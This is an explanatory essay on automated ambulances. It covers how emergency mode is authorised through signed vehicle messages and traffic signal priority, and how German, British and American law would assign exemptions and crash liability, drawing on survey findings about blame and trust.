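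A reasonable procedure is for the dispatcher to turn on emergency mode when assigning the call, and for the crew to confirm or change it before leaving for hospital. Either should be able to end it. The crew also needs an override for when it loses contact with the control room or comes across a crash on the way home. The vehicle itself should only check that someone with authority has made the claim, and record who made it and when.

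If a dispatcher cancels the call while the ambulance is halfway across a junction on red, the ambulance should clear the junction before it switches from emergency mode to the civilian priority order. Switching immediately might make it brake in the path of other cars.

### Signed messages between vehicles

Another vehicle sees none of this procedure. A paper permit doesn't help it either. Kyrgyzstan, for example, now requires the permission for emergency lights to appear in the vehicle's registration documents, according to 24.kg's *Мигалки по новым правилам, кабмин ужесточил требования к спецтранспорту* (2026), but a passing car cannot read those. Vehicle-to-vehicle radio offers a digital equivalent, which works roughly as follows:

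1. An authority checks that the operator is entitled to emergency status and issues the ambulance with certificates. A certificate is a small file, signed by the authority, that links a cryptographic key to a list of permissions.
2. The ambulance broadcasts its position, speed and direction up to ten times a second. In emergency mode, it adds a block of data on its lights and siren, and can request right of way.
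3. It signs each message with a private key stored in protected hardware.
4. A nearby car uses the certificate to confirm that the right key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It also checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the certificate is still valid.
5. The car compares the claim with the permissions. A family car can have a valid certificate for ordinary messages, but without the emergency permission, other vehicles should discard its claim to be an ambulance.

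In the European scheme, set out in standards from the telecommunications body ETSI, the certificate has separate permissions for being an emergency vehicle, requesting right of way and requesting free passage at a traffic light. The American scheme uses the engineering association IEEE's 1609.2 standard. ETSI based its certificate format on that standard, so the checks are much alike.

The two schemes differ more in how they withdraw a permission. The American design circulates lists of revoked certificates. The European one mainly stops issuing new certificates to a vehicle and lets the existing ones expire. Under European policy, each certificate lasts no more than a week, but a vehicle may hold up to three months' supply. A stolen ambulance radio could therefore keep sending valid claims for weeks, unless the authority keeps the supply for emergency vehicles much shorter.

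A valid signature proves only that the vehicle is allowed to make emergency claims. An ambulance crew driving home could still make one, and the message would pass every check. To prevent this, an ambulance service's dispatch system could issue a second permission for each call, which the ambulance would attach to its messages. The permission would expire at the end of the call or after a time limit.

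The time limit on the permission is hard to set. Suppose most calls take 40 minutes from dispatch to hospital. If the permission lasts 30 minutes, many ambulances will have to renew it with a patient on board, perhaps where there is no mobile signal. If it lasts two hours, a dishonest crew could use it for another 80 minutes after a typical call, unless the dispatch system cancels it sooner.

### Priority at traffic lights

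Signed requests can also turn a traffic light green. The ambulance sends the junction a request with its approach lane and expected arrival time. Equipment at the junction checks the signature and permission, then grants or refuses the request. If the request is granted, the signal controller ends the green phase for crossing traffic, runs the usual amber and all-red intervals, and gives the ambulance a green light. The controller returns to its normal cycle when the ambulance cancels the request after passing, or after a set time if no cancellation arrives.

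Engineers call it preemption when a traffic signal interrupts its normal cycle for an emergency vehicle. Buses more often get a weaker form of priority, where the signal controller holds a green light for a few extra seconds or starts the next one early. A planned transfer of a stable patient could reasonably get this weaker priority too.

Signal preemption removes much of the conflict between obeying traffic law and getting the ambulance through. The ambulance can keep moving without breaking a rule if the light is green when it arrives, and drivers on the crossing road see a red light whether or not they hear the siren. Some risk remains because two emergency vehicles may arrive from different directions, and the controller can give only one of them a green light.

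Older systems trigger the traffic signal with a coded flashing light or a simple radio transmitter, and many have weaker checks or none. In the United States, the Safe Intersections Act of 2005 made it a federal crime to use such a transmitter without authority or to sell one to an unauthorised user. Signed requests make prosecution easier because they record the certificate used to request each green light.

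### False claims and failed checks

Every extra check stops some false claims but adds another way for a real ambulance to be denied priority. Certificates lapse, radios break, and dispatch networks go down, often during the disasters that keep ambulances busiest. The numbers below are invented for a city with 100,000 genuine emergency runs and 1,000 false claims a year.

| Evidence required | False claims accepted | Real runs refused |
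|---|---|---|
| Lights and siren only | 1,000 | 0 |
| Signed certificate | 100 | 100 |
| Signed certificate and permission for the call | 10 | 600 |

Requiring a certificate blocks nine false claims to emergency priority for each real ambulance it refuses. Also requiring permission for each call blocks only 90 more false claims but refuses 500 more real ambulances. Whether either requirement is worthwhile depends on what happens to an ambulance after it is refused.

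Refusing an ambulance priority at a traffic light does little harm, because it can still stop, look and cross on red under its own exemption, as most do today. But a false claim disrupts the whole junction, and may do so many times a day. The check at traffic lights can therefore be strict, and a certificate that includes permission to request priority is probably right for them.

A robotaxi on a narrow street should do the reverse and make way for lights and siren alone, even without a signed message. Pulling over for a fake ambulance delays it by a few seconds, while failing to move for a real one may block the road for minutes. Most ambulances and cars also lack the radios to exchange signed messages, so a robotaxi that waited for one would ignore nearly every siren. A valid message is still useful when an ambulance is around the corner, because the robotaxi can start looking for space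 earlier.

The ambulance's own switch to emergency mode calls for a third arrangement, in which the crew can override the check and the service reviews each override afterwards. Without an override, a strict check could leave the ambulance waiting at red lights with a dying patient because a server was down. If the check happens afterwards, a mistake takes up the reviewer's time instead of delaying the patient. This arrangement accepts a greater risk of false claims by insiders to avoid holding up real ambulances, so it depends on the review being genuine. Uttar Pradesh's transport department shows the risk of letting a service police itself, so someone outside the service, with no emergency lights of their own, should see the override records.

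## Who sets an automated ambulance's priorities, and who answers for a crash?

The law now divides responsibility for an ambulance's driving between its manufacturer and its driver. In an example from McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, the manufacturer must fit brakes that work, and the driver must decide when to use them. If an automated driving system (ADS) makes that decision instead, someone has to take on the driver's duties. McLachlan and colleagues also ask who would take on a driver's duty to keep children's seat belts fastened, which could pass to the car or to an adult passenger. For an ambulance, the law also has to reassign the permission to drive through red lights and the duty of due regard.

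### Exemptions without a driver

California and New York give their exemptions to the driver of an emergency vehicle. If no human is driving, a court could treat the automated driving system, or the organisation behind it, as the driver and apply both the exemption and the duty of due regard. It could instead decide that nobody qualifies for the exemption, in which case an automated ambulance that crossed on red would be breaking the law, however carefully it crossed.

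The British and German exemptions for ambulances apply to the vehicle, so they might extend more easily to an ambulance without a driver. The duty of care is harder to transfer, at least in Britain, where careless driving is an offence committed by a person who drives. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 partly addresses this by requiring safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. For an ambulance, the regulator would have to decide which drivers to compare it with, because careful ambulance drivers sometimes go through red lights, unlike careful taxi drivers.

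In Germany, the answer depends on the level of automation. Under Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the Road Traffic Act as amended to May 2026, a person who switches on an automated driving function counts as the driver even without touching the wheel. That person must stay alert enough to take over at once, so they cannot treat a patient in the back. The Act has separate rules for vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area and have no driver. A remote "technical supervisor" can switch off the ADS or approve an unusual manoeuvre but does not have to watch the whole journey.

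### Germany's rules for automated emergency vehicles

Section 1k of the German Act covers self-driving vehicles for the armed forces, police, fire brigades, rescue services and disaster relief. The government proposed it in a bill on autonomous driving, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Parliament passed the bill that May with some changes, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), and the current Act still refers to section 1k vehicles.

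Under the bill's wording, section 1k allows these vehicles to depart from the ordinary technical and operating requirements only as far as is strictly necessary. The vehicles must be intended for official public tasks and built or equipped for them, and their use must show due regard for public safety. A private company's planned patient transfers might not count as an official task.

An ambulance would need some of these departures, because several of the ordinary requirements could strand a patient.

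| Requirement for other self-driving vehicles | Possible effect on an ambulance |
|---|---|
| Stop safely if the only way to continue would break traffic law, and propose a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor | It waits for approval at each obstacle |
| Stop safely if the radio link fails | It stops with a patient on board because it has lost its signal |
| Stop safely at the edge of the approved area | It cannot reach a specialist hospital just outside the area |
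| Stop safely if someone on board switches off the ADS | It stops unless a crew member can leave the patient and drive |

Under the first requirement, civilian vehicles put obeying the law above making progress, unless a human supervisor approves an exception. The supervisor must assess the proposed manoeuvre and may approve it only if it does not endanger traffic. This procedure suits a robotaxi that needs to cross a solid line to pass a crashed car, but it would suit an ambulance badly if it applied at red lights. If each approval took 10 seconds, 12 red lights would delay the ambulance by two minutes, about as much time as lights and siren usually save.

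The procedure probably would not apply there, because an ambulance that crosses on red under a valid exemption is not breaking traffic law. But the ADS would need confirmation that the exemption applies. For German ambulances, the exemption depends on the urgency of the call, so the dispatcher's instruction is part of the legal basis for the manoeuvre.

Section 1k allows a priority ordering for ambulances but does not specify one. "Due regard for public safety" is an open term of the kind German law already applies to human emergency drivers, and the bill does not turn it into a minimum margin or a speed limit.

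### Who should rank the rules?

German law already requires self-driving vehicles to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the system cannot avoid endangering someone's life, it may not weigh the people involved by personal characteristics. Under these rules, an ambulance could still rank making progress above stopping at a red light, but it should not treat its patient's life as worth more than a pedestrian's in an unavoidable crash.

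This is close to what Censi and colleagues want. They think public regulation, rather than engineers, should set the main priorities, including those on safety and liability.

One of their experiments shows why liability belongs on that list. They fed a test car's planning software false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the rulebook instead put avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault first, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. This second ordering protected the car's owner from blame but led to a faster impact.

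A manufacturer has an interest in that second ordering, and it would be particularly dangerous in an ambulance. Fault depends on the traffic rules, and an exemption frees the ambulance from many of them. If other drivers must make way, the software might classify a crash with a driver who didn't hear the siren as that driver's fault and give avoiding it a lower priority. In New York, where emergency drivers are liable for damages only if they are reckless, even fewer crashes would count as the ambulance's fault. A public regulator should therefore require the safety score to count danger to people regardless of who would be at fault.

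Parliaments have good reasons to leave part of the ordering out of legislation. They are slow to revise numbers, and a manufacturer knows better than a ministry how reliably its sensors detect a cyclist. An ambulance service knows its patients, equipment and hospital routes. Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* that developers could add "house rules" as refinements of the public rulebook. They also mention that Singapore's technical guidance for automated vehicles already recommends a hierarchy of rules for resolving conflicts in the law, so a public body can ask for an ordering without specifying all of it.

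One way to divide responsibility for setting priorities is by who bears the consequences. When an ambulance crosses a junction at speed, people outside it bear the risk, and they have no contract with the service and no say in its policies. They also need ambulances from neighbouring towns to behave alike. Decisions that affect them should therefore be public and uniform. The smoothness of the ride mainly affects the patient and crew, so the service can decide more of that itself, on medical advice.

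| Decision | Who should make it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which traffic rules an ambulance may break | Legislature | It shifts risk onto the public |
| Minimum safety margins and the largest delay allowance | Safety regulator | They need testing and regular revision |
| Which calls justify emergency mode | Ambulance service, within national criteria | It depends on medical urgency |
| Ride limits for different patients | Ambulance service's doctors | They depend on treatment and equipment |
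| How to detect hazards and find a path | Manufacturer | It depends on the technology |

Without the regulator's limits, a service could set its delay allowance at zero to meet a contract deadline, and its ambulances would cross on red to save a second. A permitted range, such as 10 to 20 seconds, would prevent this while leaving some local discretion.

### Approving a vehicle with two modes

Approval should begin before the ambulance goes on the road. Collin and colleagues point out that an assessor can test a rulebook separately from the software that implements it, by using the rulebook to rank sample paths and checking whether the results make sense. This distinguishes a bad specification from a bad implementation. It also catches simple mistakes early, such as a priority ordering that would let an ambulance go through a level crossing on red.

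The next step is to test whether the vehicle follows the specification. Collin and colleagues propose setting an acceptable degree of violation for each rule and checking that every breach fits the priority ordering. An assessor would test the ambulance at the same junction in both modes. In civilian mode, it should wait at the red light. In emergency mode, it should cross only with the required margin, and it should still wait if the delay is within its allowance.

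A two-mode vehicle fits their framework less well than a taxi does. They regard a rulebook as a set of preferences that does not suddenly change when the scenario does, which makes a vehicle's behaviour more predictable in untested situations. Emergency mode deliberately changes those preferences. This need not undermine the principle, provided that each mode has one fixed ordering and only an authorised person can switch between them, so that the vehicle cannot decide for itself that heavy traffic is an emergency.

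The switch between orderings needs its own tests, because neither ordering covers the moment of change. Suppose an ambulance is travelling at 100 km/h in a 60 km/h zone when the dispatcher cancels the call. Under the civilian order, it is now 40 km/h over the limit, and law ranks above comfort. The software might brake at 6 m/s² to reach the limit in about two seconds, which could throw a standing paramedic forward and surprise the driver behind. Braking at 1.5 m/s² would take about seven seconds. The vehicle needs a transition rule that allows a short, gentle return to the limit, and an assessor should test that rule when the ambulance is at high speed, on the wrong side of the road and in the middle of a junction.

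Assessors should also test failures in both modes. An ambulance that loses its radio link could finish the journey under the civilian ordering, or keep the last confirmed mode until it reaches the hospital. Both are defensible, but someone has to choose one and test it before an ambulance loses its link with a patient on board.

Road trials can add only limited evidence. After *n* runs without a crash, the true crash rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The American crash rate on the way to a call with lights and siren was 5.4 per 100,000 runs, so showing that an automated ambulance is no worse would take about 55,600 runs without a crash (3 ÷ 0.000054). Ten ambulances each answering five urgent calls a day would need about three years. Collin and colleagues warn that changing a vehicle late in validation may invalidate such statistics, so a major software update could restart the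 count. Miles driven in civilian mode would help test the sensors but include no emergency crossings.

Germany would let the emergency services do much of this assessment. Section 1k allows ministries and state authorities to give their own bodies the approval tasks that the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) performs for other self-driving vehicles. The government's reason was that emergency vehicles have special equipment and work under special conditions. That is a fair reason to involve people who know emergency work, but those people might be under pressure to get new ambulances into service, and a state office that approves one model every few years would struggle to build expertise. The KBA could approve the civilian mode and the shared safety rules, leaving the emergency functions to a specialist body.

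### Records that show due regard

After a crash, someone has to reconstruct what the ambulance did and why. Manas and colleagues argue that automated vehicles must be able to give legally defensible explanations of their actions, particularly after crashes. They describe an experimental system in which a language model interprets the relevant traffic law and explains the decision. This could help a jury, but it would be weak evidence by itself because even a fluent explanation may not match the calculation that steered the vehicle.

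The German Act requires the vehicle's keeper, which here would usually be the ambulance service, to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, software version, the status of the lights and any commands from outside. In comments that the Bundestag published with the bill, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, pointed out that the bill did not require manufacturers to make this storage possible. The current Act does require this. People with a legal claim after a crash can also demand the data they need from the keeper.

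These records would show that an ambulance crossed at 25 km/h with its blue lights on, and perhaps that a dispatcher had ordered emergency mode. They would not be enough to show due regard, because the list does not expressly cover the positions of other road users, the colour of the traffic light or the other paths the software considered. The duty to store data also applies only on certain occasions, such as crashes, near misses, unplanned swerves and interventions by the supervisor. Uneventful crossings on red might therefore leave no record, although they would be the best evidence of how the ambulance usually drives.

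A fuller record would include the mode, who authorised it, the ordering and thresholds in force, and the scores of the main alternatives. For one crossing, it might show that waiting would have added 38 seconds, that the nearest car was 6 seconds away and that the required margin was 3 seconds. A monitor like the one in Sartor and colleagues' simulation could flag every breach for storage.

The record should also let someone else check the vehicle's own data. Collin and colleagues recommend scoring a completed path from what happened, rather than from the vehicle's estimates at the time. Comparing that score with one based on the estimates helps identify the source of an error.

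| Finding after the crash | Likely source | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS estimated a 6-second margin, but it was really 1 second | Sensing or prediction | Manufacturer, unless the service neglected maintenance |
| The ADS estimated a 1-second margin and ignored a better path | Planning software | Manufacturer |
| The ADS met its required margin, but the requirement was too low | Priority ordering | Whoever set the margin |
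| The patient's condition did not justify emergency mode | Decision to switch it on | Ambulance service |

Crashes will often have more than one cause. An ambulance service might choose a small safety margin because a manufacturer exaggerated what its sensors can do, and both should then answer for the result.

### Would a lenient standard protect the manufacturer?

New York's reckless disregard standard probably would not protect a manufacturer from a claim that the ambulance was defective. The statute concerns a driver's conduct and disregard for others. A product claim depends on whether the vehicle was reasonably safe, so it requires no proof of what a driver was thinking. A manufacturer also doesn't make the split-second decisions that led the courts to be lenient.

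A manufacturer might reply that it only built what the public service ordered, and American law gives some federal contractors a defence of this kind. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A court might refuse to extend this defence to a city's ambulances, but the case shows how liability can depend on who sets the priority ordering. A manufacturer would want the service to specify every threshold, while the service would prefer to buy a finished product and leave the manufacturer liable.

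If the service kept its lenient standard and the manufacturer gained one too, a bystander hurt by an ambulance's careless crossing might have nobody to claim against. If only the service kept it, injured people would sue the manufacturer, which might then make the ambulance more cautious than patients need. It would be simpler for the service to compensate injured bystanders regardless of fault, then recover the money from the manufacturer if the product was defective.

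German law already works partly like this. A vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries that its operation causes, whether or not anyone was careless. The 2021 bill also required the keeper's insurance to cover the technical supervisor. The Bundesrat wanted keepers to record the supervisor's name because an injured person might otherwise struggle to identify one employee at an outside contractor. The current list of stored data does not include the name, although the KBA may collect it from the keeper. The injured person has less need to identify the supervisor if the keeper pays first.

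### The Himeji survey and blame on the crew

Legal responsibility can differ from what people think is fair. The fire service staff in Himeji who trusted automated ambulances less in emergency driving also told Yamazoe and Yamaguchi whom they would hold most responsible if a highly automated ambulance crashed. Nobody on board this imagined ambulance needed to use the steering wheel or pedals.

| Party held most responsible | Non-emergency driving | Emergency driving |
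|---|---|---|
| Onboard crew | 21 (61.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| ADS or its manufacturer | 8 (23.5%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 (14.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |

Most respondents blamed their own colleagues, even though those colleagues were not driving the vehicle. Of the 34 staff, 30 blamed the same party in both conditions. Of the other four, two switched from blaming the crew to blaming the manufacturer, one switched from the crew to the fire department, and one switched from the manufacturer to the crew.

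The respondents also rated from 0 to 10 how much of the total responsibility their chosen party should bear. The 18 who blamed the crew both times gave it an average of 8.44 for non-emergency driving and 8.56 for emergency driving. The seven who blamed the ADS or manufacturer both times gave averages of 7.86 and 7.14, and the five who blamed the department both times averaged 6.80 in each case. Of these 30 respondents, 26 gave the same rating in both cases.

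Most of these staff had between 6 and 20 years' experience with emergency vehicles, but they were not experienced in automation. Their average trust in automated vehicles in general was 3.32 out of 7, and they rated the need for automated ambulances at 3.29. They were more positive about automation's potential to reduce their workload, at 4.50. In the comments, 19 expressed distrust or anxiety about automated driving, and nine doubted that the system could recognise situations reliably. Only four mentioned the operator's responsibility, and all four blamed the crew in both conditions. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened during it.

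The survey is a poor guide to how blame would be divided after a real crash. It covers one station, and the question did not describe the crash or whether anyone could have prevented it. "Operational responsibility" was not defined further, and respondents could not divide the remaining share among the other parties. The option "onboard crew" covered both someone in the front seat and a paramedic treating a patient in the back. Some respondents may have pictured a colleague supervising the road, since some comments still referred to a driver.

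Even so, the answers fit a wider pattern of blaming people for what automated systems do. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. They also cite research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm. Ambulance crews are especially exposed to such blame because people already see them as professionals in charge of the vehicle.

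A stop button could make the problem worse. The German Act requires that people on board be able to switch off the ADS, which is a sensible safeguard against a plainly malfunctioning vehicle. But a paramedic bent over a patient cannot see the junction ahead. After a crash, a lawyer or an ambulance service that wanted to avoid paying could still ask why the paramedic did not press the button.

The law should hold crew members responsible only for what they decide, such as confirming emergency mode for a patient who does not need it or overriding a warning without a reason. Britain's 2024 Act offers a partial model. It gives a "user-in-charge", someone in a position to take control of the vehicle, immunity from many driving offences while the ADS is driving. A paramedic in the back probably would not qualify but has even less influence over the driving, so the case for protecting them is at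 least as strong. A service that wants someone to supervise the road should assign a crew member to do only that, which would remove some of the staffing benefit of automation.

### Patients' willingness to ride

Patients have also been wary of automated ambulances. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi describe a 2018 study by Scott Winter and colleagues, in which people were less willing to ride in an automated ambulance than in one with a human driver. Their feelings about the idea partly explained the difference. In work from 2019 and 2020, including a case study in Hungary, Azamat Zarkeshev and Csaba Csiszár also reported limited readiness to use automated ambulances and called for more public information.

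These results resemble the Himeji ratings, but Winter and colleagues compared automated with human driving, while the Himeji survey compared two kinds of automated driving. Because the survey did not collect the same ratings for a human-driven ambulance, it cannot show how much of the staff's anxiety in emergency driving comes from the automation. A fast drive through red lights may worry them whoever is driving. The patient studies predate the recent spread of robotaxis, and attitudes may have changed since.

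Reluctance among patients or crews could affect care, even though it isn't evidence that the vehicle is unsafe. A conscious patient who refuses to board may lose more time than the ambulance could save. A crew that distrusts the system may keep interrupting it, and each unnecessary stop delays the patient. Early services could keep a qualified driver in the front seat and use automation first on planned transfers, where the patient can be asked beforehand and there is time to change vehicles. The service would be choosing for an unconscious patient, so it should have evidence that the automated drive is at least as safe as the human one.
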